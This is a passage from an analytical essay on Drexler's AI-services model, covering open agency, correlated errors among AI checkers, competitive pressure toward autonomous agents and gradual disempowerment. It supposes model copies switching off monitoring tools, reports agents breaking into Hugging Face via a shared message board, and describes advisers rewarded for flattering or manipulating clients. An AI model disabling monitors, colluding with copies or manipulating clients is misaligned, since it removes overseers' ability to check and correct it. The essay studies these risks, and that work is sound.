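| The trained weights | What training left there, nothing from use | Perhaps a disposition, but no pursuit of anything until a copy runs | None |
| One running copy | Until the session ends, or longer if it can save files | Usually none, though training may add one | Yes, for its own session |
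| A team of copies | Shared files and messages | Whatever the team's assignment leaves open | The coordinator, if the team has one |
| The company's whole deployment | Records of use, which may feed later training | The company's commercial aims | Managers for updates, clients for individual tasks |

A model's weights, or parameters, do nothing while stored on a disk, but they matter because they contain everything the copies have in common. Drexler had already worked out the advantages of sharing centrally trained weights in 2019, using a fleet of self-driving cars as his example. N agents gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, so a thousand agents collect a thousand hours of experience every hour. Each agent also bears 1/N of the training cost, so a $100 million training run adds $100 to the cost of each of a million copies. If engineers promptly correct the cause of every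 new error, any one agent's chance of encountering that error is at most 1/N.

The 2019 report allowed for vast numbers of identical copies, but it assumed that they would do similar tasks, as cars do. Language models pool learning across very different tasks, and much of what they learn comes from text that people wrote, not from the copies' own work. The arithmetic about errors still applies, but it depends on someone noticing the first case, and until then all million copies have the same fault.

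A running copy of the model looks most like an agent, because it chooses its next action based on a goal. In his 2025 essay on what AI systems want, Drexler called this "responsive agency", meaning that a model applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role. Most copies lose their context when the session closes, and a copy like this is both a service and a bounded agent.

Teams are more troubling because a team with a coordinator, shared files and a three-year assignment has a lasting memory, a long-term goal and a single point of decision, even if each member works for only an hour. Such a team is Ngo's overseer, built from copies of one model. Agents can also form a team without their developers deciding that they should. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did this through their message board, which gave them a shared memory.

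A company's whole deployment has enormous reach but much less unity. One copy may negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller, and neither knows what the other copies are doing. Drexler's retrospective *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes the state of the art as "a pool of resources, not a creature". The essay *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* says the model needs revising for general-purpose networks, but it credits him with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge unified system. The power to change every copy at once lies with the people who run the company.

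Copies can still act alike without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose a model handles 100 million sessions a day. In one session in 10,000 a monitoring tool blocks its work, and in 2% of those cases the model switches the tool off. Copies of the model would then disable 200 monitors a day without knowing about each other. A human organisation would need a good deal of coordination to act on a common tendency at this scale. The behaviour still falls well short of a takeover plan, because the copies don't time their actions or divide up the work.

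### Open agency

In February 2023 Drexler proposed a way of using general models for large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, without handing the project to one agent. He called it an open agency. In outline it works like this:

1. People state a goal, and several models propose competing plans. Most of the proposals end up in the bin.
2. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people choose one.
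3. Task agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule.
4. Separate monitors report the results to people, who revise the plan.

The opposite arrangement, which he calls a unitary agent, is one opaque system that plans, chooses, acts and reports. He accepts that this may be efficient and harmless for narrow jobs such as driving a car. For a large project he prefers the open agency, partly because its goal arrives as a prompt that people can replace. The open agency also adds rival planners and independent critics to the planner and executor that Dai and Shah discussed, so if a planner hid a harmful step, other systems would have reason to find it.

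The proposal divides work into roles, and Drexler says explicitly that one very capable model could fill all of them. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". This is how he reconciles AI services with general models, and it is also the part of the proposal most open to criticism.

A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model* points out that having many parts doesn't make a system's goals easy to change, since the goals of corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies can be notoriously hard to shift. The reader asks for an analysis of concrete designs, which seems right. Giving a system its goals as prompts won't help much if the monitors' reports reach people late, or if people approve whatever the critics recommend.

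A second difficulty concerns the planner. If it is weak, the agency will produce only what people could have planned themselves. If it can devise plans far beyond human ability, then the planner is already the kind of system that people were worried about, and the agency's other components have to contain it.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler argues that nobody needs to trust the planner, because the arrangement as a whole can be trustworthy even when its components are not. He had argued earlier that collusion is fragile, and he adds that limited channels between the systems make it harder still. He says similarities between systems, such as shared histories, make collusion easier. Two copies of one model have the same history until they start running. Drexler would therefore want diverse models, and in *Orchestrating Intelligence* he expects models from different groups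 to cross-check each other.

He also gives an economic reason to expect diversity. Training cost rises with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, and developers normally increase both together, so a model a tenth of the size costs about a hundredth as much to train. The computing budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could produce 100 models with 50 billion each. Drexler admits that specialised models have so far achieved only limited results, which he blames on the cost of human expertise and coordination. He expects AI to reduce that cost. However, many specialised models will probably start as copies of a general model with some extra training, in which case they inherit its faults.

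### Checkers with the same blind spot

A critic that shares the errors of the system it checks can fail as thoroughly as if the two were colluding, even when they aren't cooperating towards an improper goal.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses α for the chance that a checker misses a particular fault. α varies because some faults are harder to see than others. The chance that k similar checkers all miss a fault is then the average of α^k over all faults.

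Suppose a single checker misses 20% of faults. If all faults are equally hard to see, α is always 0.2, and three checkers together miss 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if one fault in ten is invisible to every copy, and each of the others has a one-in-nine chance of being missed by any given checker, then one checker still misses 20% and three together miss about 10%.

| Number of checkers | Faults missed if all are equally hard to see | Faults missed if one in ten is invisible |
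|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Testing one checker on its own cannot show which column applies. An organisation that measured a 20% miss rate for its critic and then installed five copies might believe it had almost eliminated errors when it had only halved them.

Real models do have such blind spots. The same paper cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models, which on average failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors when they checked their work. They caught the same errors when the work came from outside. Some of the blindness must therefore come from a copy's context, so a fresh copy that receives the work as someone else's may be a better critic than the copy that wrote it.

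*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much voting among programs improves correctness. The researchers had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems, discarded the programs that failed basic checks, and had groups of the rest vote. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time. A vote among five raised this to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the improvement expected from independent failures.

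Changing the instructions made little difference. Groups that mixed prompt styles, including one that asked for unconventional solutions, achieved 44% of the possible gain, against 42% for groups with a single style. This suggests that giving copies of one model different personalities does little to make their opinions independent. It is a weaker test of Drexler's proposal, because every program had the same job. None had instructions to criticize another's work, or information that the others lacked.

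Groups of five copies of the same model were correct more often than mixed groups, 94% of the time against 91%. Good programs that fail together can still beat a varied set with weaker members. A company that cares about average results may therefore choose five copies of its best model, even though voting would improve a mixed group's accuracy more.

Using different companies' models helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. A text model from Meta and a related model that could also handle images gave the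 same wrong answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong. Adding a new skill had left the old mistakes almost unchanged, so specialists built from a common base may also share many of their mistakes.

They also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found something closer to the reverse in programming, where the strongest models' failures were least like those of other models. The first study measured whether models chose the same wrong answer, and the second measured whether they failed the same test, so it remains unclear whether models' mistakes will become more alike as models improve.

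Forecasting gives even higher figures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar network designs as causes. But these figures need careful interpretation, because a surprising event surprises everyone and some correlation is therefore unavoidable. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

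Shared failures also distort how models judge each other's work. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) covers 18 models from six families and finds behavioural dependence both within and between families. The more a judge's failures depended on those of the model it was judging, the more readily it endorsed that model's answers. In an open agency, critics would therefore be most lenient towards the planners whose failures were most like their own.

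The most recent of these measurements can help in choosing a critic. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a version of Grok. They measured similarity by running pairs of responses through a compression program, which saves more space when two texts share patterns, and adjusted the result for how often each character appeared. They then measured how much the models' wrong answers overlapped on ten unrelated sets of questions, using a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. When pairs were sorted instead by how much their answers differed in meaning, the overlap in wrong answers was almost the same across pairs. Choosing a critic whose responses share fewer patterns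 with the model's own can thus roughly halve the excess of shared errors, but not eliminate it.

Tieman and Markou tested bare models, but for agents they recommend comparing the whole set-up, including instructions, memory, tools and past interactions. Two copies of a model could differ more than their shared weights suggest, especially if one can run a test that the other cannot. A critic with access to a laboratory result has information from outside the model's training, and so does one that can run a proof checker. Drexler expects AI to deliver more and more software with machine-checkable proofs, but nobody has a checker that can tell whether a ten-year plan is wise.

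The number of critics in an open agency is weak evidence of its safety without evidence about whether those critics share errors. The argument for mutual checking was stronger for the separately developed systems that Drexler described in 2019. With general models, developers have to deliberately make the critics independent and measure whether they have succeeded.

### A patchwork of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from a view close to Drexler's and cite his model as a precedent. They suggest that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each lack general intelligence but have complementary skills. In their example, a coordinator and several helpers produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone.

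Like Drexler, they treat generality as a property of the collection and expect cheap specialists to remain in use alongside the best general models. In this view, AGI is a "state of affairs" in a mature economy of agents, where people mostly direct the agents and verify their work.

They differ from Drexler on what the parts are and who puts them together. His basic part is a bounded service that someone requested, while theirs is an agent that can delegate, buy skills from other agents and join lasting groups. They argue that such groups may have aims distinct from those of their members, as corporations do. A loose network could become a general intelligence without anyone designing it, either quite suddenly through a better coordinator or with no coordinator at all, and people might not recognise it at once. The network could even set the objectives itself and hire people for narrow tasks,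 reversing the roles in an open agency.

The two accounts also differ on whether similarity between agents is an advantage. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage of digital agents over human organisations that they may be copies of a single base model, which reduces conflicts of aim within the group. Drexler lists similarity among the conditions that help systems collude. Both can be right, since the similarity that helps copies work together also makes them poor at checking one another. Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of defence, which they say would be robust if the layers' failures were largely uncorrelated. Monitors built from the same model as the agents they watch would undermine that condition.

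Their hypothesis rested partly on gaps in what single agents could do. For example, most models still had time horizons below three hours. As individual models fill these gaps, a network can add less skill, though it can still lower costs and increase scale.

Tomašev and colleagues propose detecting a patchwork by watching for networks that routinely solve problems, across many fields, that no single member can solve. That test suits a network of specialists, but a network of copies of one very capable model might never meet it, because any copy could do each task by itself. Such a network could still do a million of those tasks at once.

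## Does competition push AI systems towards agency?

A company can limit a general model to short, bounded jobs even if the model could do more. The second main reply to Drexler is that companies that do this will lose to less cautious competitors. The argument is that software that places orders, flies drones or runs laboratories on its own will be faster and cheaper than software that waits for permission, so agents will gradually replace bounded services.

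This reply combines four pressures, and each can exist without the others.

| Pressure | How it would change a company's purchasing software |
|---|---|
| To let AI act | It places orders instead of recommending them |
| To let AI act for longer unaided | It runs for a month between reviews instead of a day |
| To give AI open-ended goals | It cuts costs as far as possible, indefinitely, instead of keeping one warehouse stocked |
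| To merge systems into one | One trained system handles purchasing, pricing and hiring, and people can no longer read what passes between its parts |

A service in Drexler's sense may take actions and run for a long time, as long as its job ends. Evidence that competition favours AI that acts on its own is therefore compatible with his model. Pressure towards open-ended goals would count more against it, because such goals distinguish his AGI agent from a service. Pressure to merge systems would weaken the safeguards that depend on keeping them separate.

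### Advisers and agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern makes a detailed case against "tool AI", which leaves people to take any actions. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools because they will be both more intelligent and worth more to their owners.

The economic argument for agency starts with the delay that human oversight causes. By Amdahl's law, if a human overseer accounts for half of each decision's time at a high-speed trading firm, better software can at most double the firm's speed. Profitable firms therefore can't have many overseers, and when something goes wrong, people may not understand the fault in time to stop the losses. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because of faulty software.

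People can also make decisions worse. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the work to several programs and picked among their suggestions. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

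Gwern adds that clients want results rather than advice. Someone who asks for a route wants to arrive, and would happily skip the driving.

These are good reasons to let AI act without human intervention, but not to give it open-ended goals. A trading program can make decisions in microseconds, stay within a loss limit and stop when the market closes.

### What approval costs

The more often people have to approve an AI system's work, the more they delay it. If an AI agent carries out a job of 200 steps one after another, and a supervisor needs 30 minutes for each approval, approving every step adds 100 hours.

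| What the supervisor approves | Total time if each step takes one minute | Total time if each step takes six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| The plan and the result | 4.3 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Every step | 103 hours | 100 hours |

If each step takes a minute, a company that approves every step takes 31 times as long as one that skips approval, so it can't compete on speed. Approving only the plan and the result adds just 30% to the time, which many customers might accept in return for fewer disasters.

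If the agent becomes ten times as fast, the company that approves every step barely speeds up. The company with two approvals finishes much sooner, but it now takes four times as long as a rival with none. Faster AI therefore increases the pressure to drop even light supervision, although in many markets nobody would mind waiting an extra hour.

Supervisors also cost money. If each job needs two half-hour approvals, one person can supervise eight jobs in an eight-hour day. A company with 8,000 jobs a day would need 1,000 supervisors, and it would be tempted to check only a sample or to have AI do the checking.

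All of this creates pressure to let AI act and to interrupt it less, whether the agent has a narrow goal or a very broad one.

### Does acting make AI more intelligent?

Gwern's second, bolder argument is that building and running a neural network involves many choices, and a system that learns to make them well will outperform one that can't. While it computes an answer, a network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to keep going and when to look something up. During training, it can choose which examples to learn from next. It can also ask for new data, run experiments or help design its successor.

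Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the number of tests a system needs. Suppose a system has to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees, to within one degree. Testing at random temperatures takes on the order of a thousand tests, but a system that chooses each temperature can start at 512 degrees and halve the remaining range each time, which takes ten. For an error of ε, as a share of the range, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log₂(1/ε). This is a toy problem, and realistic savings are usually smaller.

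By acting, a system can also learn things that its original data doesn't contain. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions missing from those games.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do whatever a tool can do. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Even then, the proof compares only performance, while a buyer also has to consider the damage a wrong action could do.

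Most of the actions in Gwern's examples take place inside the computer. One main example is attention, a mechanism that lets a network concentrate on part of its input. Attention greatly improved machine translation, but a translator that uses it is still a bounded service. So the argument supports giving AI more control over its own computation and data. Only some examples, such as laboratory experiments, would require a system to act in the outside world, and an experiment can also be a bounded job.

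Shah answered that separate services could supply the same improvements. One could select the training data and another could design the network, so the finished product would benefit without controlling either process. He still agreed with Gwern's conclusion because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services. Such gains would create pressure to merge systems, though the comparisons of teams with single agents suggest that the strength of this pressure depends on the task.

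The computer scientist Boaz Barak expected tools and agents to specialise rather than compete. He thought it was hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed body of data. He therefore expected very large predictive models to provide most of the capability, even inside agents. He described GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter on top. The forklift was a network trained to predict text, and it accounted for 99.9% of the computation. Barak accepted that people would build agents and that humans need not always be in the loop.

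If Barak is right, agency adds little to a system's intelligence. But judging by his figures, it is also cheap to add. If the predictive model costs $100 million and takes 99.9% of the computation, the adapter that makes it an agent costs about $100,000, so any company that can afford the model can afford the adapter. Predictive training doesn't prevent agency either, since GPT-3 was already good at imitating agents when it had been trained only to predict text.

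Barak's percentage is for a model from 2022. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which fits Gwern's argument. But much of that training consists of coding and mathematics problems that end when the model submits an answer, so it does more to support letting AI act than to support giving it open-ended goals.

### When the chief executive adds nothing

Ngo extends the argument from actions to goals. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he imagines a company whose chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and its narrow systems merge into one that makes decisions and carries them out. This system may well receive an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than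 other threats.

All four pressures appear in this story, but Ngo supports some of them better than others. Human management is slow and expensive, so the owners have a reason to let AI act and to leave it running. The systems will merge only if one system performs better than several that exchange reports. Ngo says that someone may well choose an unbounded goal, but that doesn't mean competition requires one. A board could instead tell the system to open one factory within budget by December, and then set the next target.

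A company might still lose out to competitors if its board sets short-term goals for its AI system. A system judged only on this year's profit would reject a project that costs $10 million now and returns $50 million in three years, while a rival's system with a longer horizon would accept it. The board could approve the project itself, but in Ngo's example people can no longer recognise good three-year investments as well as AI can. So competition gives owners some reason to set longer-term goals for their AI systems. A three-year goal still has a time limit, though, and competition gives owners less reason to remove the limit altogether.

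Drexler replies by distinguishing tactical decisions from strategic ones. He concedes that when AI makes better decisions than people, considering both speed and quality, competition will drive people to hand those decisions over. His examples of tactical control are vehicles, missile defence and high-speed trading. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less clear criteria but allow more time. People can then use AI's abilities without giving up control, because a system that can make an excellent decision can also propose several excellent options.

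Choosing among the options doesn't have to be slow. A leader in a hurry could scan the list and go with a gut feeling. Leaders can also approve a strategy in advance that includes very fast responses. American nuclear strategy, for example, has developed over decades, but it provides for an immediate counterstrike.

The chess example seems to count against this, because people eventually lost games while choosing among the programs' excellent suggestions. But everyone agrees on what it means to win at chess. A board that has to weigh higher profits against fewer job losses is partly deciding what it wants, and an AI can't simply know that better than the board does. People therefore have more to contribute when the criteria are in dispute than when the owners have settled on a single number, as in Ngo's example.

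The nuclear example is less reassuring than Drexler intended. Someone who approves a rapid response years in advance can't know what the circumstances will be when it happens. Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategic one. If automated defences on two sides exchange a thousand responses overnight, their leaders may have few options left in the morning.

People who choose among options also depend on whoever describes those options. Drexler points out that an adviser trained to produce results has a reason to manipulate its client, because advice produces results only if the client accepts it. For example, a plan might be worth 10 points if the client follows it and nothing otherwise.

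| Description of the plan | Chance that the client accepts | Average points over all clients | Average points when the client accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Flattering | 90% | 9 | 10 |

Training an adviser on its average result over all clients rewards flattery. Drexler recommends optimising for the result given that the client accepts the plan, which removes that reward. This is harder in practice than in the table because clients differ. If developers simply average the results for clients who accept, an adviser can raise its average by discouraging clients for whom the plan would go badly.

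Market competition may undermine even honest training. Drexler warns that if developers compete for users, the most appealing AI adviser may win even when its advice is harmful, much as false news stories can attract the most attention. Leaders could then keep their formal authority while an AI system shaped most of their choices.

### How much freedom AI gets in practice

In 2025, the large AI companies set out to sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects some of their statements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and Google announced an agent that could learn a task from a demonstration. The supplement attributes this to user demand and investor excitement, and adds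 that an AI must take more initiative to do longer tasks. The companies were promoting their products, so the statements are better evidence of what they wanted to sell than of how much freedom customers gave the agents.

Anthropic uses AI for far more work than it lets AI do without close supervision. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September 2026. A month earlier, AI had completed only about a quarter of the company's research and development with no more than high-level supervision.

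Users of Claude Code make a similar compromise as they gain experience. They turn off step-by-step approval more often but also interrupt the agent more. This is the kind of shift to lighter supervision we would expect from the approval example.

Armed forces face stronger pressure, because delays can get people killed. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots for its drones. By 2019, Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose decisions people could only audit afterwards. In Ukraine, radio jamming added another reason for autonomy, since a drone that loses contact with its pilot usually misses. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Drexler expected this kind of tactical control, and a gain this large makes it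 very hard for either side to refuse it.

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should willingly step aside for AI, as Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He insisted that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang also warned against handing over control. These statements fit Drexler's prediction that senior people will choose to keep their authority, but promising to do so is easy before AI can govern better than people do.

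In remarks published in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Amodei said his view was more mixed for tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought giving AI more agency was clearly desirable in many such cases, and expected it to save many lives. Driving requires split-second reactions, but drug design takes months or years, so the pressure to let AI design drugs alone comes from quality, cost and the harm that delay does to patients. Drexler's concession about decision quality covers such work, but AI control is spreading well beyond the fast tactical tasks he used as examples.

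All three of Amodei's examples are tasks that end. Together with the evidence from companies, users and armed forces, they show strong pressure to let AI act and a more cautious move towards letting it work unsupervised for longer. They provide little evidence of pressure towards open-ended goals.

### Building AI without agency

Some researchers want to resist these pressures by changing how AI systems are designed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers were. Scientists could use it in their research. Companies could also use it to estimate the chance that an agent's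 proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.

If Gwern is right, a Scientist AI would do worse as a researcher than an agent that could run its own experiments. But it wouldn't have to compete with agents if it were used to check them, because companies could sell the two together. It could also make approval faster. If it checked each step of the 200-step job in two seconds, it would add less than seven minutes to the original 3.3 hours. Companies could then check every step without falling behind, provided that the checker was reliable and didn't share the agent's blind spots.

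In 2025, Bengio launched LawZero to develop the idea. As a nonprofit, it has less need to win customers, but the companies that build agents would still have to adopt its checker.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has tried to slow down while continuing to build agents. In September 2026, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. On 30 November, he announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the main stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not responding to a security incident. Anthropic had also paused model launches. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the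 frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

Six weeks is a long time in the race between AI companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a six-week pause in pretraining set a company back by the full six weeks, it would lose half of a three-month lead.

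The actual effect is probably much smaller, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and the waiting periods in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Median estimate of the effect |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
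| Waiting 14 days before using new models for AI research | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for legislation | The same two milestones come about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland thinks the pretraining delay figure is slightly too low. The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid AI progress, though so far it has promised only an experiment. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

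*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The estimated delay is 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. These delays are longer than a single wait but still modest, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses use the project's modelling, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

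In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day commitment hopelessly small. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop.

The delays show that competition leaves a leading company some room for restraint. Anthropic announced them less than two weeks after its shares began trading, so having public shareholders did not rule out a costly decision. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders, which makes it a poor test of how Ngo's profit-maximising firm would behave. The company also did not promise to build less agentic models, and the 14-day wait only postpones one use of them.

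In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can also encourage caution. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, whose success also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic drives its rivals to race by racing towards superintelligence itself to gain this influence. Competition for staff could in principle favour bounded agents too, but only if enough skilled people cared about the difference when choosing where to work.

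## What dangers remain if growth is fast and no single agent exists?

AI services could do great harm even if nobody built an AGI agent. Drexler lists several ways this could happen in his report, and he doesn't claim that his model removes these dangers. He expects some warning, because small failures usually come before large ones, as small aircraft crashed before large ones did. But he concedes that change could be faster than ever before if existing computers are powerful enough for superhuman AI. That could leave people too little time to act on a warning.

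### Harm that somebody chooses

Drexler regards services as neutral, so they would help people who want to do harm as well as everyone else. They would also help to detect and stop such people, and it is unclear which side would gain more. He puts the reckless building of AGI agents in the same class of danger because it would also be a human choice.

Other harms can occur without malice. A service that one customer values may threaten someone else's job, business, privacy or military security. Both sides may have legitimate interests, so these conflicts have to be settled through politics and the law, not better engineering.

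Drexler is most pessimistic about services that people enjoy but that harm them. AI already makes games more addictive, surrounds people with opinions they like and tunes messages to be appealing whether or not they are true. More capable systems could be much better at pleasing the people they harm. Such a system can meet every part of his definition of a service, and customer satisfaction would not be evidence that it was safe.

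### Judgement under fast change

Wei Dai thought Drexler had neglected a related problem. Drexler writes about what people might choose to do with AI, but AI also changes the conditions in which they choose. Dai raised this with him before the report came out, and Drexler replied that the problem was "critically important", but the finished report gave it three short paragraphs.

Distributional shift occurs when an AI system meets situations unlike those it learned from, and Dai applies the idea to people. A parliament may judge new technologies fairly well when an important one arrives every few years and its effects are visible before the next vote. If ten arrive every year, each vote concerns a technology whose effects nobody has seen. Dai also worried that the report would give developers an excuse, since they might reason that comprehensive services are coming anyway and that how people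 use them is someone else's responsibility.

Shah was more hopeful and suggested services that estimate how disruptive a technology would be, point out people's blind spots, or check whether a plan closes off later choices. Dai asked how anyone would build them, since there are few historical examples to train on and a narrow forecasting system could easily miss the new effects that matter most. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have created many of the risky technologies. Shah had no detailed answer and relied on the general observation that AI keeps mastering more complex tasks.

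Much of Drexler's case relies on safeguards that end with a person who approves a plan or picks one of several options. Anything that makes people choose badly weakens all of those safeguards at once.

### Harm that nobody directs

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes disasters for which no single person or machine is responsible. A robust agent-agnostic process tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It makes little difference who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

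In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. By the time people realise that these companies are not preserving what humans need, they are too dependent on the companies to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch then retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce drives every version.

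He also describes a much faster scenario, in which two countries set their warning systems to retaliate automatically and a false alarm starts a war. Putting people in charge of the response doesn't prevent the war if they have orders to retaliate and the information they get from the system is false.

Paul Christiano objected that the companies in the main story must contain badly aligned AI after all. If a company's AI served its shareholders, it could compete as hard as any rival and still give them the proceeds, because looking after people would cost very little. An AI chief executive that served its board would also warn the board about the likely outcome.

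Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition would erode it. Boards would tell their AI executives to stop consulting them, because consultation was slow and rivals had already stopped. If each of 10,000 decisions then preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about, and the losses compounded, only about 37% would remain. Owners could correct early losses if they noticed them, so the outcome depends on whether they keep requiring consultation despite the competition.

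*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader argument about economies, states and cultures. These serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work. American workers have received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does the work instead, people lose their wages and the power to strike. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes them harder to restrain.

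All of this could happen during a boom. Suppose an economy grows a hundredfold while workers' share of income falls from 60% to 3%. Workers would earn five times as much as before, but their spending would have little influence on what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet basic needs despite the growth.

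A service doesn't need to be an AGI agent or have its own goals to replace a worker, and a set of services that covered every task could replace nearly all workers. So if Drexler's model comes true, the main premise of the argument holds.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that societies would decline so quietly. He objects that the feedback in such accounts only makes matters worse, whereas people normally organise and resist. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of AI could likewise provoke a reaction long before AI ran the economy. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because Jedlička expects major social conflict instead. Resistance would have the best chance early on, while governments and companies still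 needed people's work.

### The box turned inside out

Jan Kulveit's *box inversion revisited* (2023) had earlier compared these dangers with the classic ones. In the classic picture, people try to keep a powerful AI in a box. The inverted picture puts the people in the box, with an increasingly powerful economy of AI services pressing on it from outside. Kulveit hypothesizes that most problems in either picture have a counterpart in the other.

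| Problem with one powerful agent | Counterpart in an economy of services |
|---|---|
| Its concepts may not match those people use to say what they want | Regulators' categories may not match the services that turn out to be dangerous |
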